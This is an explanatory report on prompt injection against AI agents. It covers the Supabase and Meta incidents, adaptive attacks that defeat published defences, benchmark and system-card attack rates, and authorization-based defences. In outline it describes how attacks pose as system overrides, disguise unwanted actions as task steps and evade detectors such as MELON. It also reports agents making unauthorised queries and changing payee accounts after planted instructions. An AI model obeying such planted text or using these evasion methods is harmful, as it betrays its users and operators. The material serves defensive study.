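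A person might have made such a check. Supabase notes that most clients, including Cursor, ask the user to approve each tool call, but warns that users tire of approving them.

Supabase said it knew of no customer who had lost data this way. It had tried wrapping query results in warnings to the model and had experimented with classifiers that look for dangerous content. It says these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. It now advises developers never to connect an agent to live customer data. This is sensible, but Supabase admits in the same article that many of its users build alone and have only a live database.

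The server also has a read-only mode, which would have stopped the agent from writing the tokens into the ticket. Willison noted that the documentation already recommended this mode when the demonstration became public. In a July 2026 copy of the documentation, Supabase still recommends, but does not require, both this mode and a setting that limits the agent to one project. Without that setting, the agent can access every project in the account.

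### Password resets for strangers

The Supabase attack was a demonstration, but criminals exploited an AI support tool at Meta for about six weeks in 2026. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska, the tool helped people who had lost access to their Instagram accounts and could email them a password reset link on request. The system was supposed to check that the email address belonged to the account, but it didn't, so an attacker could name someone else's account and have the link sent to their own address. If the owner had not switched on two-factor authentication, the attacker could then set a new password and log in.

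The attack was possible because the tool could start a password reset for accounts that did not belong to the person using it. Meta's letter doesn't list what account information the tool itself could read, but the attack didn't depend on this, because the attacker gained access to the account's messages and personal details after logging in.

Meta (2026) announced in March that its AI support assistant would act on users' requests, including password resets, and that some people who couldn't log in already had access to it. The letter calls the tool "High Touch Support", and the press linked that tool to the assistant. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that attackers tricked the chatbot simply by asking it to use their own address.

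"Tricked" may be the wrong word. Meta wrote that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and attributed the failure to a bug in separate code. This account fits the description of the attack, although it also suits Meta, which was responsible for the code either way. The attackers were users of the tool and asked for the service it was built to provide, without hiding or overriding any instructions. An ordinary web form connected to the same code would have sent the same links. The case is therefore closer to Hardy's compiler than to the Supabase attack, with an email address in place of a file name.

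Meta's entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists a breach that began on 17 April, was discovered on 31 May, and affected 20,225 people. Whittaker reports "at least" 20,225, but the figure is more likely a maximum, because Meta told Nebraska that its count of 37 users there was an upper bound and that the real owners may have accessed some of those accounts.

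On the day of the discovery, Meta disabled the tool, removed the faulty code from service and cancelled the outstanding links. It also required the owners of affected accounts to authenticate again. It promised to add the missing comparison of email addresses before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems elsewhere in the company. None of the measures in the letter changes the model.

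### Is prompt injection wholly an authorization problem?

Hardy's analysis suggests that if an agent never had more authority than its current task required, a planted instruction could do no significant harm, even if the model followed it. On this view, prompt injection is a new form of an old authorization problem.

Meta's case gives this view some support, since one comparison in ordinary code would have stopped the attack whatever the model did, but it hardly counts as prompt injection. The Supabase demonstration is better evidence because if the agent had used the support worker's role, it could not have read the tokens even if it had followed the instructions in the malicious ticket.

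An agent limited to a support worker's role can still misuse the permissions it keeps. A planted message might persuade it to give the next customer a false telephone number for the help desk. The permission checks would pass because the agent is allowed to read the ticket and write the answer, and it could not do its job with a narrower role. Supabase seems to accept that a similar risk remains when permissions are restricted, since it calls prompt injection its main concern even in read-only mode.

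Some experiments described earlier show this kind of harm. The shopping assistants in Magentic Marketplace had permission to pay any business they chose, and fake awards led the weaker ones to choose badly. In Lee and Park's market, the gloomy sentence wiped out most of the profit even when a policy check kept prices within set limits.

Tighter limits could prevent the attack, but they would also take away the agent's discretion. The town's operator could allow the baker to buy only from one mill, in one quantity, at one price. A malicious notice would then achieve nothing, but the baker would have no use for its judgment, and the operator could replace it with a standing order. People give agents discretion because they can't specify the right choice in advance, and whatever discretion remains is open to influence.

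Another answer is to widen authorization to cover decisions as well as actions, as Zhang and colleagues do in their definition of injection. A visitor has no authority over the baker's choice of mill, so a visitor's false notice about weevils in one mill's flour becomes an authorization failure too. The claim is then true of these cases, but mostly by definition. The function $\text{allow}(p, a, o)$ still has no input for what influenced the choice, so to enforce the wider definition, the system would have to track which text affected which action.

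Even with that definition, the source sometimes does have authority. If the operator asks the baker to follow the mill's advice on how much flour to order, the mill may legitimately determine the quantity. A mill that recommends twice what the bakery needs is abusing authority that the operator gave it. A spending limit would cap the loss, but the baker would need to know something about baking to notice the bad advice.

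## How well do trained resistance and filters hold up?

As long as the baker has to choose a mill or a quantity, the bakery's safety depends partly on how the model handles what it reads. Developers can train or prompt the model to resist planted text, or run a filter that removes the text before the model sees it. These defences often do well against published attacks, but most have done badly against attackers who keep adjusting the text until it works.

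### How the defences work and where they fail

The easiest defence to add is a warning in the system prompt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recount that early developers added lines such as one turning browsing off, and attackers soon learned to add a line turning it back on. A warning sits in the same prompt as the planted text, which can contradict it or claim an exception. Some warnings work better, as one did with Papadopoulos and colleagues' coding teams, but a warning can also make agents refuse harmless requests.

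Developers can also change how the prompt presents untrusted text. With Spotlighting, they add markers that separate trusted from untrusted text and explain the markers to the model. With prompt sandwiching, they repeat the user's request after the untrusted text. Both methods assume that planted text works by distracting the model from the user's task, so an attacker can get around them by presenting the unwanted job as a step that the task requires. For example, a notice in the town might falsely claim that the mill accepts orders only from customers who have completed a new formality. Repeating the user's order for flour would not help the model recognize that the claim is false.

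A more ambitious approach is to train the model to follow the vendors' ranking of authority, from the system prompt down to tool results. The training examples contain conflicts between these sources, and the model learns to follow the higher-ranked one. StruQ and MetaSecAlign apply the idea to two ranks, instructions and data, and include injection attempts in the training examples in the hope that resistance to them will carry over to new attacks. Nasr and colleagues usually defeated this kind of training by making the planted text resemble a system prompt. Ye and colleagues' experiments would predict this, since the models they probed judged a text's source largely by how it sounded.

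A filter is usually a small classifier trained on harmless text and known attacks. It gives each incoming text a score, and ordinary code blocks anything above a threshold. One attack that got past such a filter looked like a routine company rule about keeping records. A filter strict enough to block it would probably block many real company rules too.

False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. Nakibly and Babo found a rate of one hidden attack per 3.3 million items on GitHub. At that rate, a filter that wrongly flags one harmless item in a thousand would raise about 3,300 false alarms for each attack. Attacks may be far more common on a notice board whose readers can make payments, but the town's designers would have to choose the filter's threshold without knowing the rate.

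Adding a second layer helps less than multiplying the failure rates would suggest, because an attacker looks for text that both gets past the filter and persuades the model. If a filter misses 10 percent of attacks and the model obeys 10 percent, only 1 percent would succeed if text that gets past the filter were no more likely than other text to persuade the model. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks also worked when several filters ran together. They still recommend filters as one layer of a defence, because filters are easy to add and stop careless attackers.

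Some defences depend on a secret. The detector DataSentinel instructs a model to repeat a hidden key and flags an attack if the key is missing. The successful attacks gave the model a plausible new definition of its task, and the model still repeated the key, so the detector did not flag them.

MELON, another defence of this kind, runs the agent twice. The second time, it replaces the user's request with a request to summarise the tool results. If the agent still makes the same tool calls, they probably came from planted text rather than the user. An attacker who knows this can write an instruction that applies only when the agent is not summarising.

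### AgentDojo

Many of the low attack success rates that developers report come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues released in 2024. As Hofer and colleagues describe it, agents work with tools that read and change a stored state, in four suites of tasks:

| Suite | What the agent works with |
|---|---|
| Workspace | Email, calendar and cloud files |
| Banking | Accounts and transactions |
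| Travel | Booking systems |
| Slack | Team messages |

Each of the benchmark's more than 900 tests combines a legitimate user task with an injection task, such as sending calendar events to an outside server. The attacker's text appears inside realistic content, such as the body of an email, and ordinary code checks the final state to see whether each task succeeded.

AgentDojo scores utility and security separately. Utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes, measured with and without an attack. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the injection task. A low attack success rate means little without the utility score. Hofer and colleagues found that the small model Gemma3-4B resisted attacks better than Qwen3-4B but also completed fewer legitimate tasks. Some of Gemma's apparent security may be an inability to follow complicated instructions.

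AgentDojo's main limit today is that its standard attacks are fixed. A developer can train a model or tune a filter until those attacks fail, but the resulting score is weak evidence of how it will handle new ones. The average score also depends on the mix of tasks. A bare command succeeded against Qwen3-4B about 25 percent of the time in Slack and 20 percent in Banking, but almost never in Workspace or Travel. Because AgentDojo tests one agent at a time, it also can't measure how a planted claim spreads through a team.

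AgentDojo is still useful as a set of environments for running new attacks. Nasr and colleagues used it this way to test several defences, and Hofer and colleagues used it for all their tests.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, tested twelve published defences by the standards of cryptography. They assumed that an attacker knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. Their automated attacks ran in a loop:

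1. Propose some candidate texts.
2. Try them on the defended system and score the results.
3. Keep the most promising candidates.
4. Use the scores to write better ones.

In one version of the loop, a language model proposed the candidates, and reinforcement learning adjusted the model's weights after each round. In another, a genetic algorithm kept the best texts and a language model suggested changes to them. A third used gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the output, but Nasr and colleagues found this method unreliable for text. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences by hand.

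For each defence, they chose the attack that seemed most likely to work and used much the same tests as the original developers, with some additions. The rates below therefore can't be used to rank the defences. RPO and Circuit Breakers protect against jailbreaks, and the rest protect against prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Success of the best automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted and untrusted text | Above 95% |
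| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised warning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains on attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter the text | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Filters the text | 71% |
| DataSentinel | Uses a hidden key | Every case tested |
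| MELON | Runs the agent twice | 95% |

Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching had let as few as 1 percent of AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeed, and MetaSecAlign had a reported rate of 2 percent. An attacker who knew exactly how MELON worked succeeded against it 95 percent of the time. An attacker who did not know about the defence still succeeded 76 percent of the time, because it happened to find text that worked only in the real run.

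On a selection of defences and scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69 percent of cases, while the human competitors, taken together, succeeded in all of them. A defence can therefore withstand a strong automated test and still have weaknesses that people find. The comparison is between one program and many people, so a typical person may not beat the search.

The study shows that a determined attacker can get past these defences, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. In the filter tests, the attacker received the filter's confidence score after each try. A visitor to the town would see, at best, whether the baker did something odd, which would make the attack harder. The visitor could still practise on a copy of the filter if its developer has published it. The experiments also used models from 2025 or earlier, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama-3.3-70B,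 and a stronger model behind the same filter might obey injected instructions less often.

Training may also be able to produce more resistance than the table suggests. Nasr and colleagues point out that image classifiers gained real robustness only when researchers generated fresh attacks against the model during training. The defences in the table that train on attacks used fixed or weak ones. Training against an attacker that keeps improving could work better, at least against the kinds of attack included in training.

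### Automated attacks on agents in 2026

Hofer and colleagues reported more moderate results in June 2026. They paired five user tasks with four injection tasks in each of AgentDojo's four suites, for 80 pairs in total, and attacked the models with two automated methods, GCG and TAP. GCG needs access to the model's weights and surrounds the attacker's command with 30 tokens of apparent gibberish. TAP, which needs only the agent's responses, uses one language model to write injections in plain English and another to score the responses, then refines the best attempts.

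The researchers ran each method in a single-task version, which tailors the text to one pair of tasks, and a universal version, which searches for wording that works across many pairs. They repeated each search four times and tried each resulting text six times. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

| Target | GCG, single-task | GCG, universal | TAP, single-task | TAP, universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
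| Qwen3-4B | 23.0 | 24.1 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5 | Under 1 | Under 1 | 4.5 | 4.7 |

The GCG texts for GPT-5 came from searches on small open models, because OpenAI does not publish GPT-5's weights. Texts made this way also did badly against most other commercial models, though a universal text worked 7.7 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash. An attacker therefore gains little by tuning gibberish on a small model. The plain English that TAP produces might transfer better.

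TAP also took less time, about 0.6 hours per single-task search compared with 1.5 for GCG. Choosing replacement tokens at random worked about as well as following the gradients, so access to the model's weights seems to have added little. If so, keeping the weights secret protects a model less than one might expect, because TAP, the better attack, doesn't use them.

GPT-5 mostly ignored text that posed as a system override, the approach that worked best on Qwen3-4B. The successful attacks made the unwanted action look like part of the user's task. Nasr and colleagues defeated prompt sandwiching this way, and ToolHazard's reasoning-criteria template takes the same approach. Trained resistance seems to have made the crudest commands much less effective while leaving plausible ones fairly effective.

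A rate of 4.7 percent is far below the rates of over 90 percent in *The Attacker Moves Second*, but the two studies attacked different models with different amounts of effort. Hofer and colleagues' settings allow only about a hundred candidate texts per search. Their scoring model was also inaccurate. Only 29 percent of the attacks on GPT-5 that it scored as successful actually succeeded, so a more accurate model would probably lead to stronger attacks.

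The strength of the attacking model mattered even more. When GPT-5-mini wrote the universal attacks instead of GPT-5, the success rate against GPT-5 fell from 4.7 to 0.4 percent. A measured rate can therefore become outdated as attackers get better models, even if the defended model never changes. The universal attacks never worked against GPT-5 in the Travel suite, which the researchers had left out of the search.

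### Rates from the laboratories

AI companies publish some of their own results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests. VentureBeat reports these figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's card of February 2026:

| Setting | Attempts | Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted coding environment | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Graphical interface, extended thinking | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
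| Graphical interface, extended thinking | Up to 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Graphical interface, extended thinking | Up to 200 | On | 57.1% |

A single attack success rate can't summarize this model's resistance. The model withstood every attack in one setting, but in the other the success rate ranged from under a fifth to over three quarters, depending on the number of attempts. The safeguards helped, but persistent attacks still succeeded more than half the time.

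Prompt injection attacks on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, had a success rate of 0.41 percent in coding tasks, compared with 2.09 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026), which cites Anthropic's system card. The attacker adapted its text and had 200 attempts per scenario. Digital Applied's summary does not specify whether safeguards were on, or whether 0.41 percent is a share of attempts or of scenarios. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded, the model resisted the attacker in more than 99 percent of scenarios. If it is the share of attempts that succeeded, and attempts are independent, an attacker who used all 200 would succeed in about 56 percent of scenarios.

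According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99 percent robust against direct injection and 97.13 percent robust against indirect injection. The second figure implies that about 2.9 percent of indirect attacks succeeded. Cross's summary doesn't include the number of attempts or the state of the safeguards, so the figure could describe either a single try or a long campaign. It can't be compared directly with Anthropic's figures, which come from different tests.

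Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Claude Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 without the additional safeguards it applies in production.

None of these rates applies to Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Newer models are usually more resistant, but not to every attack. For example, ToolHazard's reasoning-criteria template succeeded more often against Gemini 3.1 Pro than against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fable 5.2's system card has a section on prompt injection in agents, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

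### What happens after 200 readings

A low rate per reading can still add up to a high risk for an agent that reads all day. If each malicious reading succeeds with probability $p$, and readings are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ readings is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If an injection succeeds in 1 percent of readings, independently each time, the chance of at least one success in 200 readings is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87 percent. If each of the town's twelve agents read one malicious notice a day, they would reach 200 readings in about 17 days.

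The calculation applies to a town in which visitors post 200 unrelated malicious notices and an agent reads each one once, but not to a single notice that stays on the board for 200 readings. The wording, the model and much of the prompt stay the same across those readings, so a notice that has failed fifty times will probably fail again. The agent's current task and memories do change, and the model's output is partly random.

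To allow for this, let $q$ be the success rate of one particular notice. Some notices work better than others, so $q$ varies, and the chance that a notice succeeds at least once is

$$P = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[(1-q)^n\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the notices that an attacker might post. This formula still treats repeated readings of the same notice as independent once $q$ is fixed. The table compares three cases in which the average rate is 1 percent.

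| How the notices differ | Chance that one notice succeeds at least once in 200 readings |
|---|---|
| Every notice works in 1% of readings | 87% |
| One notice in ten works in 10% of readings, and the rest never work | 10% |
| One notice in a hundred works every time, and the rest never work | 1% |

For a given average success rate, differences between notices can only lower the chance of at least one success, while the average number of successes stays at two per 200 readings in all three cases. In the last case, one notice in 100 succeeds on all 200 readings and the others never succeed. If each success sends a payment, the town loses just as much on average, but the losses arrive all at once.

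The published figures fall between these extremes. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8 percent of the time with one attempt and 78.6 percent of the time within 200. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 98 percent after 20. Hofer and colleagues' universal attacks succeeded at least once on 30 percent of task pairs. With 24 independent trials per pair, each with a 4.7 percent chance of success, the figure would have been about 69 percent. Some scenarios seem to resist almost every attack, while others fail fairly quickly.

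An attacker can also raise the risk again by replacing each failed notice with a different one, which gives something closer to 200 independent tries. An attacker who learns from the failures may do better than that. The agents can add to the risk by saving a false claim to memory or repeating it to one another, because a later reader then sees the claim from several apparent sources. The 87 percent figure is therefore probably too high for an unchanging notice, but it could be too low for one that someone keeps improving.

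These estimates also assume that failure costs the attacker nothing. Suppose instead that each failed attempt has a probability $d$ of triggering an alarm, after which the town bans the visitor for good. If the attempts are independent, even a visitor with unlimited patience succeeds with probability

$$P = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,d}$$

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and the filter raises an alarm on one failure in ten, an attacker who keeps trying until banned at the first alarm has about a 9 percent chance of succeeding. A filter that misses most attacks can therefore be valuable if someone acts on its alarms. The benefit largely disappears if a banned visitor can return under another name. A ban also comes too late if the first attempt succeeds, which is why some designs assume that the model can be fooled.

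## How can each agent's authority be limited?

If planted text fools the model, the damage depends on what the agent is allowed to do. In the invented town, all twelve agents can pay anyone any amount, although only the baker needs to make payments, and only to a few suppliers. The designers can limit this authority without relying on the model to recognise an attack. They can give each agent its own identity, grant it only the tools its job requires, and have ordinary code check every tool call.

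### Separate identities

A service can treat the gardener differently from the baker only if it can tell them apart. Asking the agent for its name doesn't help, because a planted notice could lead the gardener to answer "baker".

In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) used the operating-system kernel to identify which agent was calling a tool. seL4 is a small kernel with computer-checked proofs that, in certain configurations, it enforces limits on what each program can reach. Alhindi's prototype was not one of those configurations, but it used the same mechanisms. Each agent and each tool ran in its own compartment. When an agent called a tool, the kernel attached a number, called a badge, that the agent could not change. The tool used the badge to look up the caller and ignored any name in the request. The log therefore also records the true caller, even if a hijacked agent approves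 a payment in another agent's name.

The world server could open a separate authenticated connection for each agent's program and identify the agent by that connection. The town doesn't need a special kernel for this.

### Least privilege

Once the server can identify the calling agent, it can apply least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the rights it needs to do its job. The server would remove the gardener's access to the payment tool and keep the baker's.

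Designers have to remove tools that are more powerful than an agent needs, because the model can't be relied on to avoid them. According to *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), the ToolPrivBench benchmark showed that models often choose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do, and that they do so more often after a temporary failure.

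Alhindi tested GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo's banking and Slack suites to measure the effect of limiting which functions an agent can call. The model saw the full list of functions in every condition, and only the kernel's grants differed. Attacks succeeded in 48 percent of runs when the agent could call every function and in 7 percent when it could call only those its task needed. In the restricted runs under attack, the model attempted 2,095 calls to functions outside its grants, and the kernel refused them all.

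In a harsher test, a script replaced the model and made every function call the attacker needed, as if the attacker were running code inside the agent. The script succeeded in 248 of 249 cases when every function was available and in 67 when only the restricted set was available.

Every successful attack used only functions that the user's task required. About half of the successful attacks on the model used the payment function to pay the attacker. When there was no attack, the restriction also reduced the share of tasks completed from 68 to 58 percent. Alhindi found this difference statistically insignificant, but a test with 37 tasks could easily miss a real loss of that size. The restricted sets came from the benchmark's own solutions, so they were about as narrow as possible. An operator who grants tools before knowing the task would probably grant more.

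### Capabilities

Access control lists and capabilities are two common ways to record who may do what. A service can keep a list of the agents that may use it, or each agent can hold capabilities, the unforgeable tokens that Hardy proposed as a remedy for the confused deputy. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) presents one as the rows and the other as the columns of the same table.

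Capabilities make it natural to grant small rights. The baker could hold a token for paying the mill, valid until Friday, instead of a general right to make payments. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), each signed token names an agent, an action, a resource and a session, and sets an expiry time and a maximum number of calls. Before a call runs, a gateway verifies the signature and checks that the token is still valid, has calls left and matches the request. It also checks that the agent presenting the token is the one named in it. This last check makes a stolen token much less useful than a stolen classical capability, which works for whoever holds it.

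A designer can also divide one sensitive action between agents. In a team that Alhindi built to process a firm's invoices, one agent could only approve payments and another could only make them, so neither could complete a payment alone. This division gives less protection if the same planted text can reach both agents.

Capabilities can't control how an agent uses a right it properly holds. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves this for data leaks. If a destination is authorised and outsiders can observe it, a monitor that checks neither the content nor the quantity of messages can't prevent leaks to that destination. For example, a token for emailing the mill does not stop the baker from including a secret in an order that the attacker can read.

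### Policy checks on each call

A policy check can go further and read the arguments of each tool call before the call runs. Suppose the town's operator asks the baker to pay the mill $48 for Friday's flour. The payment rule could look like this:

```
# Set from the operator's request, before the baker reads anything else
task = { agent: BAKER, payee: MILL_ACCOUNT, amount: 48.00, used: false }

may_pay(caller, payee, amount):
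    if caller != task.agent:   return DENY
    if payee  != task.payee:   return DENY
    if amount != task.amount:  return DENY
    if task.used:              return DENY
    task.used = true
    return ALLOW
```

The caller's identity comes from the connection, and the mill's account number comes from a supplier list that visitors can't edit. A notice with a new account number may convince the baker, but the resulting payment fails on the second line of the function. The last check prevents a repeat payment, but the server has to run the whole function as one step. Otherwise, two simultaneous calls could both pass it before either sets `used` to true.

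Such rules also block legitimate actions that nobody foresaw. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a list of approved payees on AgentDojo's banking tasks, using two models from 2026 and 20 task-attack pairs. Without the list, both models resisted every attack. With it, the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 100 to 80 percent, because one task required a legitimate payment to someone new. The list blocked seven calls that served the attacker, but it was a net loss on this test. Its value depends on how much the operator trusts the model to resist attacks outside the test.

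### Progent and later systems

Writing rules for every task by hand would take more time than many tasks are worth. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) uses a language model to write them from the user's request. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool under conditions on the arguments, such as a maximum value, a list of permitted recipients or a text pattern. Ordinary code applies the rules, checking those that forbid calls first, and blocks any call that no rule allows. When a call is blocked, the agent receives an explanation and can try something else.

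An agent may find out what it needs only as it works. After a tool result, the model can therefore propose a new policy $P'$ to replace the current policy $P$. Let $A(P)$ be the set of all tool calls that $P$ allows. A solver, a program that decides logical formulas, checks whether

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

A new policy takes effect at once if it adds no rights; otherwise, it needs approval. A malicious email may lead the model to propose a right to write to a stranger, but the model doesn't get that right without approval. Only 6 percent of the policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

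In the main tests, the system approved every request for more rights, to simulate the most careless user. The attack success rate still fell from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on ASB, another benchmark.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a candidate successor to Progent. FORGE's rules are written in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. They can refer to earlier events and to other agents, whereas Progent's rules depend only on the current call. For example, a FORGE rule can require that a supervisor approved the agent during the current session.

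Palumbo and colleagues tested that kind of rule on five agents that looked for evidence linking drugs to health outcomes. The agents were supposed to get approval before querying a government database. They made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs without enforcement, and none when the rule was enforced. Every answer was correct in both conditions.

The table compares results on AgentDojo, in percent. The figures for completed tasks come from runs without an attack, and Progent's are from *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026).

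| System | Agent's model | Attack success, before and after | Tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, banking and Slack only | GPT-4o-mini | 48 → 7 | 68 → 58 |
| Progent | GPT-4o | 39.9 → 1.0 | 79.4 → 76.3 |
| FORGE | GPT-4o | 25.2 → 1.7 | 79.0 → 57.3 |

FORGE's policies can express more than Progent's, but on this benchmark FORGE caused far more tasks to fail without stopping more attacks. Its policy checked whether the user had asked for an action and where the target had come from, which blocked some legitimate tasks. The baselines differ, so the tests were not identical and small differences between the rows mean little. In simulated airline customer service, where the rules came from the airline's own policy, FORGE raised the share of tasks completed from 74.7 to 81.5 percent. The agents often found a permitted solution after a refusal.

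A low attack success rate can also hide rights that a defence leaves open, because a benchmark tests only the calls that the model happens to make. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, generated 10,471 possible calls from AgentDojo's 97 tasks and asked each of five defences whether it would allow them. Their score, over-privilege leakage, is

$$\text{OPL} = \frac{\sum_{c} w(c)\,\mathbf{1}[c \text{ allowed}]}{\sum_{c} w(c)}$$

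The sums run over calls that the task doesn't need. The weight $w(c)$ is 1 for a harmless read and 27 for an irreversible action that affects money or other people.

In one task, the user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The correct amount is 1,200. Progent allowed this amount, but it also allowed 12,000, 0 and 0.01. CaMeL, a defence that tracks where data comes from, refused all four. Permission Assistant, in which a model judges each call, allowed only the correct one. A single task can't rank these systems, but it shows that a system able to check arguments may still have a policy that leaves one of them unrestricted.

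### Writing to the world is a permission too

The limits described so far apply mainly to live tools, but an agent can also do harm by changing the shared world state. If the gardener can edit the supplier list, it can redirect the mill's payment, because the rule that protects the payment relies on that list.

Alhindi's invoice team had this weakness. One agent could only read suppliers' email and pass on work, while the coordinator agent could edit the bank's list of payees. The attack email contained a genuine invoice and a note telling any AI assistant to change the supplier's account number. The note reached the coordinator in 23 of 40 runs, and in 7 of those the coordinator changed the account. No money went to the wrong account in those runs, because approval had already locked in the old account number, but the next payment would have used the new one.

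Text from the email could also reach the approving and paying agents through a shared ledger, because the agent that checked invoices could write notes there. Any agent that can add free text to a shared record can therefore address everyone who reads it. When Alhindi replaced the email agent with a parser that extracted only four fields from each invoice, the note reached no agent in 40 runs.

The town's world server could keep a table of who may change each field:

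| Field | Who may change it |
|---|---|
| An agent's location | That agent, one move at a time |
| Bread in stock | The world server, when the baker bakes or sells |
| Text of a notice | The visitor who posted it |
| Author and time of a notice | The world server |
| Supplier's account number | The operator |
| Payment log | The world server, which can only add entries |

For most of these fields, agents should propose actions and leave the new values to the server. If the baker proposes selling a loaf, the server can work out the remaining stock. If the baker could write the stock figure directly, a fooled model could set it to a thousand. The server handles each proposal in five steps:

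1. Identify the agent from its connection.
2. Check that the agent may cause a change to every field involved.
3. Check the action against the world's rules and current state, such as whether the baker is in the bakery and has a loaf to sell.
4. Check whether the facts that the agent relied on have changed since it read them.
5. Apply all the changes or none, and log who made them.

The fourth step is necessary because a model may take several seconds to reply, and other agents act in the meantime. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) describes a token, used for outside actions, that contains a fingerprint of the state the agent read. If that state has changed, the agent can't use the token, and the system has to assess the action again. In the town, if the baker read about a flour delivery and the mill then cancelled it, the baker's payment would fail. The fingerprint should cover only relevant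 facts, or the baker's payment would become invalid whenever the gardener moved.

These checks keep agents within the rules but don't verify that their entries are true. For example, an agent with permission to report fires can still report one that doesn't exist.

### Delegation

Suppose the baker asks a helper agent to order flour. Giving the helper a new token with fewer rights and an earlier expiry is safer than lending it the baker's credential. Lending the credential is easier, but the helper then has all of the baker's rights for as long as the credential works.

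Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, expresses the narrowing as an operation on two sets of limits, those of the parent and those of the helper's role:

$$R_{\text{helper}} = R_{\text{parent}} \cap R_{\text{role}}, \qquad X_{\text{helper}} = X_{\text{parent}} \cup X_{\text{role}}$$

$R$ is the set of resources that an agent may use, and $X$ is the set of forbidden combinations, such as reading a confidential file and then sending a message outside. The helper may use only the resources that both sets of permissions allow, and the same rule applies to types of action and classes of data. It also inherits every prohibition from either set.

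*AGENTCAP* applies a similar rule to single tokens. A child token must have the same action and resource as its parent, no larger budget and no later expiry. It must also allow fewer further delegations, so every chain ends. But several children can together exceed the parent's budget even if each stays within it. For example, a baker with a right to make ten payments could give ten to each of two helpers. The server therefore has to count both helpers' payments against the baker's original ten.

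Agents usually get such tokens by token exchange:

1. The operator logs in, and an issuing service gives the baker's program a token.
2. To delegate, the program sends this token to the issuer, names the helper and lists the rights to pass on.
3. The issuer checks that the baker holds those rights, then signs a short-lived token that only the helper can use.
4. The helper presents the new token with each call, and a gateway checks it before the tool runs.

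The model can request a delegation, but it can't create a valid token because it doesn't have the issuer's signing key. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) implements this design in about 160 lines of Python. In the paper's test, the design blocked all four attacks, including token theft and a compromised sub-agent, while an ordinary agent runtime blocked none. These four scenarios show that the mechanism works, but not that it covers every case.

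Token exchange is also part of OAuth, a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to an account without the user's password. Muruaga points out that OAuth's version can record who is acting for whom but doesn't calculate a narrower set of rights at each step. A developer who adopts the standard still has to write the rule that narrows the rights.

Muruaga also tested limits on combinations of actions by inserting the attacker's tool call directly into AgentDojo runs. The limits reduced the success rate of data theft from between 75 and 100 percent, depending on the suite, to zero, and that of unwanted changes, such as false calendar entries, from 90.5 to 12.1 percent. The protection depends heavily on a complete list of forbidden pairs of actions. On another benchmark, omitting one pair raised the success rate of data theft from 0 to 39.9 percent. The action history also resets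 with each session, so an attacker can get past the limits by splitting the theft across two sessions.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

The version of the Model Context Protocol dated 28 July 2026 bases its token rules on OAuth. Under its *Authorization* (2026), a client must name the intended server in each request for a token. The server must check that a token was meant for it, and it must not accept or pass along any other. If the town's payment server makes this check, a dishonest server can't log in to it with a token that was meant for the dishonest server.

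A tool server often has to call another service. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the server from reusing the client's token for that call. For example, a payment server that needs to contact a bank must get a separate token from the bank's token issuer. The specification also recommends short-lived tokens, so that a leaked token soon expires.

Authorization remains optional in MCP. The rules apply only to servers reached over the web, while a server that runs as a local program gets its credentials from its environment. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes the changes in this version, such as checking which issuer sent a response, as refinements of established practice.

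The protocol advises clients to request only the rights they need, but those rights can accumulate. When a server refuses a call because the client lacks the necessary rights, the client may request a new token. It must ask for its earlier rights along with the new ones so that it doesn't lose them. This saves repeated requests in a long task, but the agent may keep rights from work it has finished.

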